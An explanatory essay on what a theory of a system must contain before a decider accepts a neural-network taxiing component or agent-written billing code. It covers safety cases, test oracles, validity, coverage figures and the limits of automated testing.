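# What a theory of a system must contain before a learned or generated system can be accepted

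## The decision to accept a system nobody wrote by hand

An acceptance decision allows a system to be used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, and whoever makes it must answer for it. Aviation authorities make such decisions about flight software, and defence ministries make them about vehicles. The maintainer of an open-source project makes a small one each time she merges a stranger's code. The decision varies much less between these settings than the paperwork does.

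For most of the history of software, people wrote systems line by line, and whoever decided whether to accept a system could ask them why a line was there. Learned components and generated systems don't fit this arrangement. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. The usual example is a neural network that reads camera images. A *generated system* is a program or model that an automated tool, such as an AI coding agent, has written and delivered to someone else. Decisions about generated code are already routine. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject) from five coding agents. Maintainers merged 71.48 per cent of them.

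### Two invented cases

Suppose a manufacturer wants aircraft to taxi without a pilot steering. A camera on the wing photographs the taxiway, a neural network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the painted centreline, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The manufacturer trained the network on 100,000 pictures and tested it on 5,000 others. The estimate was wrong by more than half a metre in only 50 of the test pictures. An official at the aviation authority must now approve or refuse the component.

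This invented component closely resembles TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network and the case study in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). TaxiNet also estimates the heading error, the angle of the aircraft to the centreline. It works in a closed loop, in which the steering moves the aircraft and so determines the next picture. The loop matters for approval because one bad estimate can lead to another. The first can put the aircraft somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, with a view of the taxiway that few of the training pictures resemble.

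In the other case, which involves only software, a water company asks a coding agent for a program that credits customers' payments to their unpaid bills. The prompt is two paragraphs long. Within an hour the agent returns 3,000 lines of code and 140 tests, all of which pass. The head of billing, who does not program, has to decide whether the company will run it on Monday.

### What the decision consists of

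The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an explicit model of such a decision for federal information systems. Its glossary defines *security authorization to operate* as a management decision in which a senior official authorises operation and agrees to "explicitly accept the risk". The model covers security and privacy rather than aircraft safety, but its parts also apply here.

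The decision to accept a system centres on a claim about what it will do, while every test result records only what it has already done. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, puts the same claim at the top of every assurance case, which is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life.

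The applicant could claim that the camera component's estimate lies within half a metre of the true distance, or make the different claim that the aircraft stays near the line. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet concerned the aircraft, which had to track the centreline to within 1.5 metres, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a later study of the same task, counts too large an angle as a failure as well as too large a distance. Boeing's requirement does not suit all circumstances. When a team at Berkeley let the simulated aircraft start up to 8 metres off the line, some runs would have failed immediately, so the team required the aircraft only to come within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and then stay there until the simulation ended.

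The decision should state those circumstances. A system's *operational domain* is the stated set of conditions for its use. For the camera, it might be daylight, a dry surface, fresh paint and one named airport. The decision should also state the purpose, because the official may reasonably accept the network as an aid to a pilot who is watching the line but refuse it as a replacement for her. An approval that omits the purpose or the domain has no clear limits, so nobody can later establish that an operator went outside it.

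The decider must also settle how much risk is tolerable. NIST (2021) points out in its guidance on authorisation that some risk remains whatever an organisation does, and each organisation determines how much it will bear. Measuring the network cannot set that limit, because the same error rate, such as 50 misread pictures in 5,000, may be acceptable on a wide, empty taxiway and intolerable beside a row of parked aircraft.

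In NIST's scheme, the system's owner assembles the evidence into a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and a plan for correcting known deficiencies. The owner may not also approve it, because that would create a conflict of interest. The approving official can delegate nearly all of the work but not the decision. NIST allows automated tools to keep the package up to date, and a coding agent could no doubt write most of the water company's package, including the tests. The head of billing must still decide whether to accept the risk, even if she can't read the code.

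The last part of the decision is to set the conditions under which the approval ends. NIST attaches terms and a termination date to an authorisation, and the official can rescind it if monitoring finds an unacceptable increase in risk or if the owner breaks the terms. A new threat, a significant change to the system or its surroundings, or the arrival of a new official can prompt a fresh review. Kapusta and colleagues treat the retraining of a model as a modification that the operator has to manage, which is sensible because a retrained network is in effect a different component. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), tells officials who approve a system with caveats to work out how users will learn of them, how to enforce them, and whether several caveats might interact to make things worse. A restriction to dry surfaces, for example,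 requires somebody to decide when a taxiway is wet.

### What conventional acceptance leans on

None of these elements concerns how the system was made, but conventional acceptance relies on that history, most plainly in aviation. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers produce requirements, a design, source code, an executable program and trace data that connect them (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarizes the governing principle: developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. An official who could never read the whole program can therefore pick a requirement and follow it to the code and its tests, or pick an odd-looking line and find out what it is for.

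The difficulty with a learned component starts at the requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, finds it difficult to specify such a function fully by the classical process. Engineers can require that the estimate be accurate, but they turned to learning largely because they could not write down what a centreline looks like in every light and state of wear. This led to the slogan "data is the new specification", which *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) takes up while asking for a systematic approach to collecting, cleaning and labelling the data. Labelled pictures specify the right answer for those pictures but not for any others.

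A network also lacks a visible design. It consists of many numerical weights, and no particular weight implements the requirement about 1.5 metres. The survey concludes that developers can no longer use traceability to show that an implementation is complete. How much this matters depends on the stakes. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, a low-criticality class of airborne software. *Toward Certification* relies on this exemption by treating the network as representing only low-level requirements, so the missing trace is not a problem at that level.

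A learned system can still have a development record, but the record now covers where the images came from, who labelled them and how the training ran. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean have recommended that data be traceable to its origins and that training be repeatable. But an applicant who has such a record may not hand it over. Boeing gave the Berkeley team its first version of TaxiNet without describing the training images, and the team learned the training parameters only after drawing conclusions from its first runs. Documentation alone also does not restore traceability. Model cards and datasheets, the standard forms for describing models and datasets, set out what to test and what to document, but according to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) they define no checkable chain from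 a stated requirement to a test result.

The water company's program has different gaps. Its code is ordinary text, and a hired programmer could read all 3,000 lines. But she could not find the reason for many of them, because the only requirements are two paragraphs of prompt and the agent filled in the rest. Suppose the billing staff never credit a payment to a bill the customer is disputing. Everyone in the office knows this rule, but nobody put it in the prompt. The agent's program credits the oldest bill first, disputed or not. If a customer pays everything she owes, both rules leave her balance at zero, so a test on such a customer passes either way. Only a partial payment would expose the difference. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a change can follow the prompt and pass the available tests but still break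 a domain rule that nobody wrote into the repository.

The tests themselves may also check less than one would expect from their number. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines merged changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. A test that passes with or without the fix may have other uses, but it is not evidence that the fix works. The samples are small and cover only speed, which ordinary tests rarely measure, but they show that being merged with tests doesn't mean a change has been checked.

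### Oracles, verification and validation

A tester needs a way to tell right outcomes from wrong ones, called an *oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle may be a formal specification, an expected value in a test file, an earlier version of the program or, as a last resort, a person who judges the output. For the camera component, the oracle is the true distance from the centreline. A simulator can supply this distance automatically because the software that draws the picture also places the aircraft. On a real taxiway, somebody has to measure the distance.

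An oracle can err by accepting wrong behaviour or by rejecting correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues define both errors by comparison with a hypothetical *ground truth* oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if it accepts only behaviour that the ground truth accepts, and *complete* if it accepts all the behaviour that the ground truth accepts. In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete.

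Coding benchmarks give examples of each failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems on which a project's own tests decide whether an AI agent has succeeded. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the solutions that passed, even after adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' own verdicts. Four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the refusals were for functional errors rather than style, as the news site The Decoder reported. The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do. It is a better measure of the gap between passing the tests and producing work a maintainer would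 accept. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests from pull requests can also be too strict, because their writers meant them to validate one specific change. Such tests may reject a correct solution that takes a different approach.

For learned components, the difficulty comes earlier, in stating the expected result. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, names this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, as the main challenge. For example, if rubber marks have covered the paint for twenty metres, it is unclear exactly where the centreline is that the estimate should match.

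An oracle that follows the specification faithfully can establish only whether the system meets that specification, which is *verification*. *Validation* establishes whether the specification describes what people need. The water company's program could pass verification against the sentence "credit the oldest bill first" and fail validation because the rule doesn't suit customers who are disputing a bill. The camera component could meet a specification of "within half a metre on 99 pictures in 100" and still be unfit if its errors come in succession. Fifty bad estimates scattered over a day may do no harm, but fifty in a row, while the low sun throws a hangar's shadow across the line, could send the aircraft onto the grass.

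ASEMS calls for both in different words, asking for evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and evidence that the set of requirements is itself valid. The glossary to NIST's risk management framework reproduces a definition that reverses the two terms, so that "verify" means to confirm that the requirements are correctly defined and "validate" means to confirm that the system implements them. Readers who find "verified and validated" in an approval document should therefore check which convention the writer followed.

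### The safety case, and the question in dispute

Evidence of all these kinds needs to be brought together. Safety engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which considers its use for the most capable AI models. Engineers are meant to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system leaves service.

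In its simplest form, a safety case has four parts: a claim, the context in which the claim holds, the evidence, and the argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, stresses that building the argument is a separate task from collecting the evidence. For the camera, the claim is that the aircraft will stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and the context is the named airport on a dry day. The evidence is the score on 5,000 pictures and, say, 10,000 taxi runs without a serious deviation. The argument might be that the component will do well in service because it did well on pictures and runs that are typical of what the aircraft will meet. This argument depends almost entirely on the pictures and runs being typical, and nothing in the score or the log of runs shows that they are.

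People who build and approve systems disagree about what evidence should support the decision to accept one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between behavioural evidence, which comes from tests, user studies and deliberate attempts to provoke failure, and mechanistic evidence, which explains why a model behaves as it does. The manufacturer has a great deal of behavioural evidence and almost no mechanistic evidence, but it can fairly reply that this is normal for the technology. Kapusta and colleagues observe of modern machine learning that "there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behavior", yet they propose a route to approval through wide testing and continued oversight. On the other side, ASEMS calls for a contractor who relies on previous experience with a system to demonstrate that the experience applies to the updated one.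 That is hard to do without some idea of what the system's good behaviour depended on. If the airport repaints its lines in a different yellow, the official has to decide whether the 10,000 earlier runs still count as evidence.

She could ask for more runs, or she could ask for a *system theory*, which is an explicit and checkable account of what this component must do, in what surroundings, and why it does it. Such a theory would cover cases that nobody has run. The head of billing faces the same choice with her 140 passing tests. Is a record of good behaviour enough for approval, or must there also be an account of why the behaviour will continue?

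## What makes an account a theory of a system

The official and the head of billing must each know what counts as a system theory before they can demand one. Such a theory must be explicit, meaning that somebody has written it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* recounts that the computer scientist Peter Naur used "theory" differently, for knowledge that a program's developers hold.

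A system theory draws on three forms of account. A *specification* states what the system must do, for example that the camera's estimate must lie within half a metre of the true distance in daylight on a dry taxiway. A *model* describes how the system or its surroundings behave. An engineer might plot the network's errors against the height of the sun and find that they double when the sun is very low. A *causal account* identifies the mechanisms behind the behaviour. For example, the network may find the line by the contrast between yellow paint and grey tarmac, which low sun weakens. Only the causal account helps the official decide whether the earlier runs still count after the line is repainted.

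### Which side has to change

People easily confuse specifications with models, because the same sentence can serve as either. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, shows this with the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. Write Gcd(x, y, z) for this relation, and P(x, y, z) for the fact that a program P, given x and y, returns z. The program agrees with the definition if

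∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)),

that is, if every answer it returns is the greatest common divisor of the numbers it received. (A program that never returns anything also satisfies this condition, so a working specification would need a second clause requiring an answer.)

Suppose the program returns 3 for 12 and 18. If a programmer wrote it to compute greatest common divisors, the definition of greatest common divisor is her specification, so she repairs the program. Turner imagines someone else who finds the program, written in a language he doesn't understand. He runs it on several inputs and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. For him the definition is a theory of what the program does, and the answer 3 refutes it, so he leaves the program alone and looks for a better description. Both people use the same formula and the same condition for agreement, and they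 differ only in what they are prepared to change.

Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. If a system disagrees with its specification, the system is wrong, whereas a descriptive model is wrong if it disagrees with the system it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Turner's earlier formula that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", but adds that this is an idealisation. Engineers do revise specifications, for instance when physics or cost rules out a requirement, or when they find that the text doesn't capture what the client wanted. Direction of fit therefore depends on a decision, which people can reverse.

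The head of billing is in much the same position as the man with the piece of paper. A hired programmer might read her 3,000 lines of code and report that the program credits the oldest bill first. The report is a description, so if a trial run shows the program crediting a newer bill first, the programmer should correct the report. Once the head of billing adopts the same sentence as the company's rule, that discrepancy becomes a fault in the program. Turner treats this change as normal in software development. Analysts form a theory of what the client wants, revise it until people agree, and then make it the specification. Turner borrows Wittgenstein's phrase and says the proposition has been "hardened into a rule".

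The change is harmless if somebody makes it knowingly. But a coding agent can write documentation from its own code, and a company can later treat that documentation as the specification. The program will then meet its specification, because the mistake about disputed bills will have become a requirement.

### Four tests

Plenty of written material about a system is explicit and checkable without being a theory of it. A log of 10,000 taxi runs is one example. To count as a theory, an account must pass four tests:

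1. It has consequences for cases nobody has run.
2. It comes with a stated scope, the conditions under which it is supposed to hold.
3. Some possible observation would show it to be false.
4. It yields an answer to what would happen if a part of the system, or a condition around it, changed.

The log fails the first test because it implies nothing about run 10,001 without an added assumption. The second and third tests work together. For example, no observation could count against the claim that the network finds the centreline whenever conditions are suitable if the only sign of unsuitable conditions is that the network failed to find it.

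A system that violates a specification doesn't refute it. If the aircraft strays more than 1.5 metres from the line, the aircraft is at fault, and the requirement still stands. The claim that this component meets the requirement can be false, and so, separately, can the claim that an aircraft meeting it is safe. A specification also does badly on the fourth test. It stays in force when the paint changes, but nobody can tell from it whether the network will still comply. For these reasons, a specification alone can't be a full system theory.

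An account can pass all four tests and still be wrong. The claim that the network follows the yellow paint is a theory of the network, even if the network actually follows the lights along the taxiway. The official can check that claim, for instance by covering the lights, but she has no comparable way to check a log.

### Degrees of agreement between a model and its system

How closely a description must match a system depends on what one wants to observe. *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002), a review of the theory behind computer simulation, makes this precise with the *experimental frame*, which specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments on it. According to the National Academies, the frame fixes the input stimuli, the outputs of interest and the context of use.

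In Zeigler and Sarjoughian's wildfire example, a model could work well for a planner but be useless to a crew fighting a fire. The crew needs to enter the actual fuel, wind and terrain and get a detailed map of the fire's spread after, say, five hours. The planner, who is comparing firebreaks, can use a coarser landscape but needs to try many patterns of lightning and weather. Each of her runs only has to show whether the fire reached the houses.

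On this view, a model is valid only within a frame, and validity has three grades. A model has *replicative validity* if its behaviour agrees with the system's, within a tolerance, in every experiment the frame allows. It has *predictive validity* if, in addition, one can set it to a state that corresponds to the system's state and correctly predict behaviour nobody has yet seen. It has *structural validity* if it also makes its transitions as the system does, step by step and component by component.

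For example, a customer of the water company owes £40 for March, which she disputes, and £60 for April. An accountant builds a spreadsheet to describe the new program and wrongly assumes that the program follows the staff's rule of never crediting a payment to a disputed bill. The experimental frame allows payments totalling up to £60, and its only output is the total the customer owes afterwards. She pays £30.

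| | March (disputed) | April | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | £40 | £60 | £100 |
| After it, in the spreadsheet | £40 | £30 | £70 |
| After it, in the program | £10 | £60 | £70 |

The totals agree for any payment the frame allows, because both methods subtract the payment from £100. The spreadsheet therefore has replicative validity. It also has predictive validity within this frame, since an accountant who enters the right opening balances will get the right total for a payment nobody has tried. It lacks structural validity because the £30 went to a different bill, and no experiment in the frame can reveal that.

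Now suppose the customer wins her dispute and the company cancels the rest of the March bill. According to the spreadsheet, she owes £30, but the program bills her £60 because it has already applied her £30 to a charge she never owed. The spreadsheet gives an answer about a changed condition, as the fourth test requires, but the answer is wrong by £30, half the bill.

Zeigler and Sarjoughian explain why matching outputs could not have prevented this. Anyone who knows a system's structure can work out its behaviour, but more than one structure can usually produce the same behaviour. They add that a more restrictive frame makes a valid model easier to find. The accountant got perfect agreement partly because she chose to record only totals. A decider who hears that a model has been validated should therefore ask which outputs were compared, and over what inputs.

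A highly detailed model can still be badly wrong if some of its components work differently from the real ones. For example, a taxiing simulator might show every crack in the tarmac but model the nose wheel's grip incorrectly.

### Four hard cases

Suppose somebody ran the payment program on every combination of two bills and one payment, each between a penny and £100, and recorded every result in a lookup table. Even ignoring disputes, the table would have a million million rows. Every case in that range would already have been run, so the first test could not be applied and nobody would need a prediction. The table's scope would be exact, and anyone could check a row. But if the company introduced a discount for early payment, nobody could tell from the table which rows would change, so the table is not a theory of the program, even though it completely describes the program's behaviour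 in that range.

For a small component that will never change, a complete table may be all the decider needs. A safety interlock with three switches and no memory has eight possible inputs, and an engineer who has checked all eight knows everything about its outputs. A complete table is impossible for the camera component. Even for a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits.

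The weights of the network are harder to judge by the first test. Together with the rules for applying them, they determine an output for every possible picture, but obtaining that output means running the network on the picture, so the weights give no prediction before the run. They also have no stated scope, and yield a distance from the centreline for a photograph of a car park just as they do for one of a taxiway. They can't be false as an account of the network, because they are the network. They can still serve as a specification for the hardware. If the computer on the aircraft returns a different number from the one the weights determine, the computer is at fault.

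The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a similar argument about ordinary programs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that programs simulating human thought were empirical theories of it. Paul Thagard objected that a program consists of instructions and doesn't describe anything, and William Rapaport answered that one can often translate instructions into statements. Translating the camera network this way gives an enormous equation for the aircraft's distance from the line. That equation is a claim about taxiways, which may be false, but the official needs a theory of the network. Newell and Simon's programs were likewise theories of human thought, not of the programs themselves, which is why the verbal reports of human subjects could contradict them.

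A training set used as a specification covers only its own pictures. If the network's estimate for one of them is two metres out, an engineer will blame the network unless she concludes that somebody mislabelled the picture. But the set fails the first test, because two networks could agree on all 100,000 training pictures, differ by three metres on another, and meet the specification equally well. If the manufacturer wants correct estimates on pictures *like* these, the theory is whatever makes "like" precise, and somebody still has to write it. The pictures don't define the scope either. If none shows a wet taxiway, the official can't tell whether the manufacturer excluded rain or never thought of it. In *Understanding*, a paper on safety assurance, Bloomfield (2026) makes the general point that raw data provide no understanding until someone organises them into a coherent account.

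The manufacturer might instead train a second network to imitate the first, using the first network's outputs as the right answers. This candidate comes closest of the four to being a theory. Given a new picture, the imitator predicts what the first network will output. Anyone can compare the prediction with the actual output, and any mismatch counts as an error in the imitator, so the imitator has the direction of fit of a descriptive model. The engineer can state its scope by listing the conditions under which she compared the two networks.

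The imitator fails the fourth test, and it is also a second network that nobody can explain. Suppose the first network relies on the paint, while the imitator relies on lights set along the line. They will agree as long as neither the paint nor the lights change. After the repainting, the first network may give a wrong distance while the imitator still gives the old, correct one. The official therefore has no reason to trust the imitator's prediction for a change that shows in the picture. The imitator gives no prediction at all for a change inside the first network. If engineers delete a tenth of the first network's weights to make it run faster, no part of the imitator corresponds to what they deleted.

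### Idealisation and stated scope

One objection to the third test is that if a theory must be open to refutation, almost every theory is already refuted, because theories idealise. Astronomers may treat planets as points with no size, an example from *True Enough*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Engineers put small wooden cars in wind tunnels, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that no scale model is faithful in every respect. An official who insisted on literal truth would have to reject all these models, along with any account of a camera and a neural network that a person could write.

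Elgin's answer is that a model need only be "true enough" for a purpose. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, goes further and argues that leaving things out can improve understanding. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a quantity of gas and ignores the attraction between its molecules. At low pressure that attraction is slight, and the law often works well. Physicists also have the virial equation,

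pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …,

whose further terms represent the forces between molecules in as much detail as anyone wants. They keep the simpler law anyway. Where it works, its success shows that attraction makes no difference worth counting, a fact that is easy to miss among the extra terms. Nobody who uses the law properly concludes that molecules don't attract each other.

Elgin permits this on the condition that a model's user knows what it covers, what it assumes and which inferences it supports, because a model is useful only relative to a purpose and a context. Physicists learn this about the gas law as students. An official who receives a manufacturer's account of a camera component has had no such training, so the account has to include this information. Bloomfield, who applies Elgin's work to safety engineering, notes that hazard analyses and risk models are selective too,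 and judges them by whether they support sound understanding and a defensible decision.

A typical idealisation for the taxiing aircraft would treat the camera and network as instantaneous. If they actually take a tenth of a second, an aircraft moving at speed v, at an angle θ to the centreline, drifts sideways by v × 0.1 × sin θ in that time. At 5 metres per second and 5 degrees the drift is about 4 centimetres, which hardly matters against an allowance of 1.5 metres. At 15 metres per second and 30 degrees it is 75 centimetres, half the allowance. The idealised account is accurate enough for slow taxiing almost parallel to the line but dangerous for a fast turn, so its stated scope must include limits on speed and angle. Limiting the scope to "normal taxiing" would not do, because a pilot can't check that the way she can read her speed off an instrument.

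The manufacturer must also state the account's scope before the trials. If the aircraft strays at 4 metres per second and the manufacturer then explains that it meant the account to cover only speeds up to 3, the third test is no longer effective, because the manufacturer could use the same excuse next time. The official may still accept the lower limit, but she should then treat the narrower account as a new one that needs its own evidence, and record that the old one was false.

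## What automated testing and environment generation produce

Automated tools can give both deciders large amounts of evidence. The manufacturer's tools could test the camera component on thousands of simulated taxiways overnight, and the coding agent could have written 1,400 tests as easily as 140. A *test artifact* is anything such a tool produces, from a single test case to a whole simulated world. Every kind of artifact supports a narrower claim than the decider needs, and what she must add depends on the kind.

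### Tests and the source of their expected values

A test case consists of an input and an oracle, usually an expected value. The water company's 140 passing tests show that this version of the program returned the expected values on 140 inputs. To rely on them, the head of billing needs a test hypothesis, which is some reason to think that the program will also return the expected values for other payments. She also needs to know where the expected values came from.

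The customer in the earlier example owes £40 for March, which she disputes, and £60 for April. A tool can produce a test in a second by running the program on her payment of £30 and saving the resulting balances, £10 for March and £60 for April, as the expected result. This test would have passed whatever the program had done with the money. It is still useful because it will fail if a later change affects how the program treats her. But it will also fail when a programmer corrects the handling of disputed bills, and a maintainer who trusts the test may then undo the correction.

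A language model that writes tests by reading the code may make the same mistake. If it writes them from the prompt instead, the expected values don't depend on the program. But the prompt's two paragraphs contain nothing about disputed bills, so the model can't infer that March should stay at £40.

Another approach is to derive the program and its tests from a common description. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with ProEvolve, a tool that generates simulated online shops and airline booking systems for testing AI agents. It starts from a graph whose nodes are items of data, such as a customer's number, and whose links include the tools that lead from one item to another. To add payment by instalments, for example, a language model edits the graph, then writes code and tests to match. These tests can catch code that departs from the graph, but if the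 graph omits a rule, the code and tests probably will too.

A failing test does not prove that the program is faulty either. In ProEvolve's shops, 90.8 per cent of the tests passed. Li and colleagues attribute 51 per cent of the failures to bugs in the tests themselves, 23 per cent to corner cases of little practical importance, and 10 per cent to tools that misbehaved. An appendix to the same paper gives a different count, attributing 292 of 810 shop failures (36 per cent) to the tests, 470 to corner cases and 48 to real defects. Adding the airline systems raises the tests' share only to 39 per cent, so the two counts must classify failures differently. On either count, at least a third of the failures came from bugs in the tests, and at most a tenth came from real defects.

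One of the faulty tests set up a "morning" delivery in a shop whose only delivery types were standard, express, weekend and holiday. The shop's code was fine. In another shop, the code used a date function without importing it, and that one error made 36 tests fail. A decider therefore has to find out what caused the failures, because their number is a poor guide to the number of defects.

### What a coverage figure covers

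ProEvolve's tests ran every line of the code it had changed, a *line coverage* of 100 per cent, although about one test in eleven failed. Coverage is the share of the items on some list that the tests have touched. For line coverage, the items are the program's lines, and a line counts as touched if a test ran it, whether or not anyone checked the result. Code that was never written isn't on the list, so it can't lower the figure. The water company's program contains no code for disputed bills, so its tests could reach 100 per cent without including a single dispute.

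Line coverage is almost useless for the camera component. The software performs much the same multiplications on every picture, so one photograph may be enough to run every line. An engineer could instead count how many of the network's artificial neurons became active during the tests, but the official could not tell from "95 per cent of neurons" which weather or paint conditions had been tested. A list of the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi would be more useful to her.

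Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicEnvGen*, measure coverage of this kind for simulated household robots. Their tool uses a language model to list the factors that should change what the robot does, along with the values each factor can take. Write C_total for the set of all pairs of a factor and a value, and C_E for the pairs that occur in at least one room of a generated set E. The coverage of the set is then

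LD(E) = |C_E| / |C_total|.

In one of their tasks, the robot must tidy a living-room floor and clean a stain, with wet wipes if there are any and otherwise with a mop. The toy on the floor may be a doll, some other toy or absent, a pillow may or may not be on the floor, and there may or may not be wipes. That makes seven pairs. The tool generated three rooms:

| Room | Toy on floor | Pillow on floor | Wipes on table |
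|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doll | No | No |
| B | Other toy | Yes | Yes |
| C | None | Yes | Yes |

All seven pairs occur somewhere, so the coverage is 1. But the factors allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and nine never occur. A robot that puts the wipes in the toy box with the doll would pass in all three rooms, because no room contains both.

Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out combinations of factors, because each extra factor multiplies the number of combinations. On their benchmark of 150 faulty robot programs, rooms for every combination exposed 141 of the faults, and the reduced set still exposed 139. However, the team created these faults by altering parts of correct programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about faults that depend on two factors at once.

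The decider should also ask who drew up the list of factors. In trials on 25 tasks, three language models identified the relevant factors with 87 to 95 per cent accuracy. When a model overlooked a factor, no generated room would vary it, but coverage computed from that model's list could still be 100 per cent. For a taxiway, the missing factor might be the shadow of a hangar.

### Counterexamples, and searches that find none

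Other tools search for a *counterexample*, an input on which the system violates a stated claim. For the camera, a search tool might generate scenarios in a simulator by varying the height of the sun, the wear of the paint and the aircraft's starting position. It could then keep the scenarios in which the aircraft drifted furthest and vary those further. If the aircraft ends up 1.6 metres from the line in even one scenario, the claim that it always stays within 1.5 metres in the simulator is false.

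Unlike most test artifacts, a counterexample settles something on its own. But the official can't reject the real component because of it until she knows that the scenario falls within the operational domain and that the simulator is realistic enough. She also can't tell from one failure why the aircraft drifted. If the scenario combined low sun with worn paint, either might have caused the drift alone, or it might have taken both.

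Generators often produce scenarios that could not occur, such as a picture of a taxiway in which the shadows point towards the sun, or that contradict the task. In Wang and colleagues' work, a room is invalid if, for example, the task places a coat in the closet and the generator leaves it on the bed. Even a correct robot program fails in such a room. With one language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, 7.6 per cent of LogicEnvGen's rooms were invalid, compared with 26 per cent for Holodeck, an earlier tool that generates rooms from descriptions. The team excluded invalid rooms before counting the faults each tool had exposed. Otherwise, a tool could appear to find more faults by generating worse rooms.

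A search that finds no counterexample proves only that this search found none. This limit applies to the checks on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's set of small turn-based computer games that test whether an AI agent can work out unexplained rules and goals. The games are useful only if they can't be won by luck, so an automatic check plays each one at random for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that can be won by accident. A longer check plays for 1,000,000 steps, and every level after the introductory one must remain unbeaten. Another sweep of 1,000,000 steps covers all the levels and looks for crashes, invalid pictures and other rare defects.

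A million steps sounds conclusive, but it amounts to far fewer attempts. If a random player takes 100 steps before it wins or has to start again, the sweep contains 10,000 attempts. Suppose that the chance of winning a level on any attempt is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the sweep includes no win is then

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

so more than a third of such levels would come through unbeaten. The ARC Prize Foundation sets exactly this rate, 1 in 10,000, as the most it will accept from a random player, and it has a better way of checking it. Another program maps a level by trying every valid action from each state it reaches and merging paths that lead to the same state. If the map is complete, the program can calculate the exact chance of a random win. For the first level of one public game, the answer is 1 in 355, which is too high for an ordinary level but acceptable for a first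 level, whose purpose is to teach the player. If a level is too large to map completely, the program can still put bounds on the chance. The complete map doesn't depend on luck at all, and in this respect it resembles the table for the interlock with three switches.

### Rules and automata inferred from runs

Some tools work in the opposite direction, starting from runs and looking for a rule that fits them. An *inferred invariant* is a property that held in every run the tool observed. From the water company's 140 tests, a tool might report three such properties:

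- The total owed falls by the amount of the payment.
- No payment exceeds £500.
- The program credits the oldest bill first.

All three held in every run, but the head of billing should treat them differently. The first is presumably something she wants, and a programmer could try to prove it from the code. The second is probably an accident of the test data. The third correctly describes the program, but for a customer with a disputed bill, it is the mistake she needs to find. The tool can't tell them apart because it uses only records of what the program did. A person who knows the business has to decide which properties should hold and over what range of payments. The first property might well then become part of the specification.

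*Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) surveys a more ambitious method, in which a tool chooses the runs itself. The result is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states whose response depends on its current state and the next input. The *learner* sends the system a sequence of inputs, records the outputs, resets the system and tries another sequence. When the recorded outputs are consistent with one another, it builds an automaton that reproduces them. A testing tool then compares the automaton with the system on further sequences, and the learner revises the automaton until the tests find no more differences. Learners that work only from existing logs can't try new inputs, so their models leave out any behaviour that isn't in the log.

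Suppose the water company's program sends a final notice after a customer misses three bills in a row. Each month has one of two inputs, paid or missed. If the learner has tried only sequences of one or two months, none of its tests has produced a notice, so it proposes an automaton with a single state that never sends one. This automaton passes every two-month test, but a test with three missed bills in a row would refute it.

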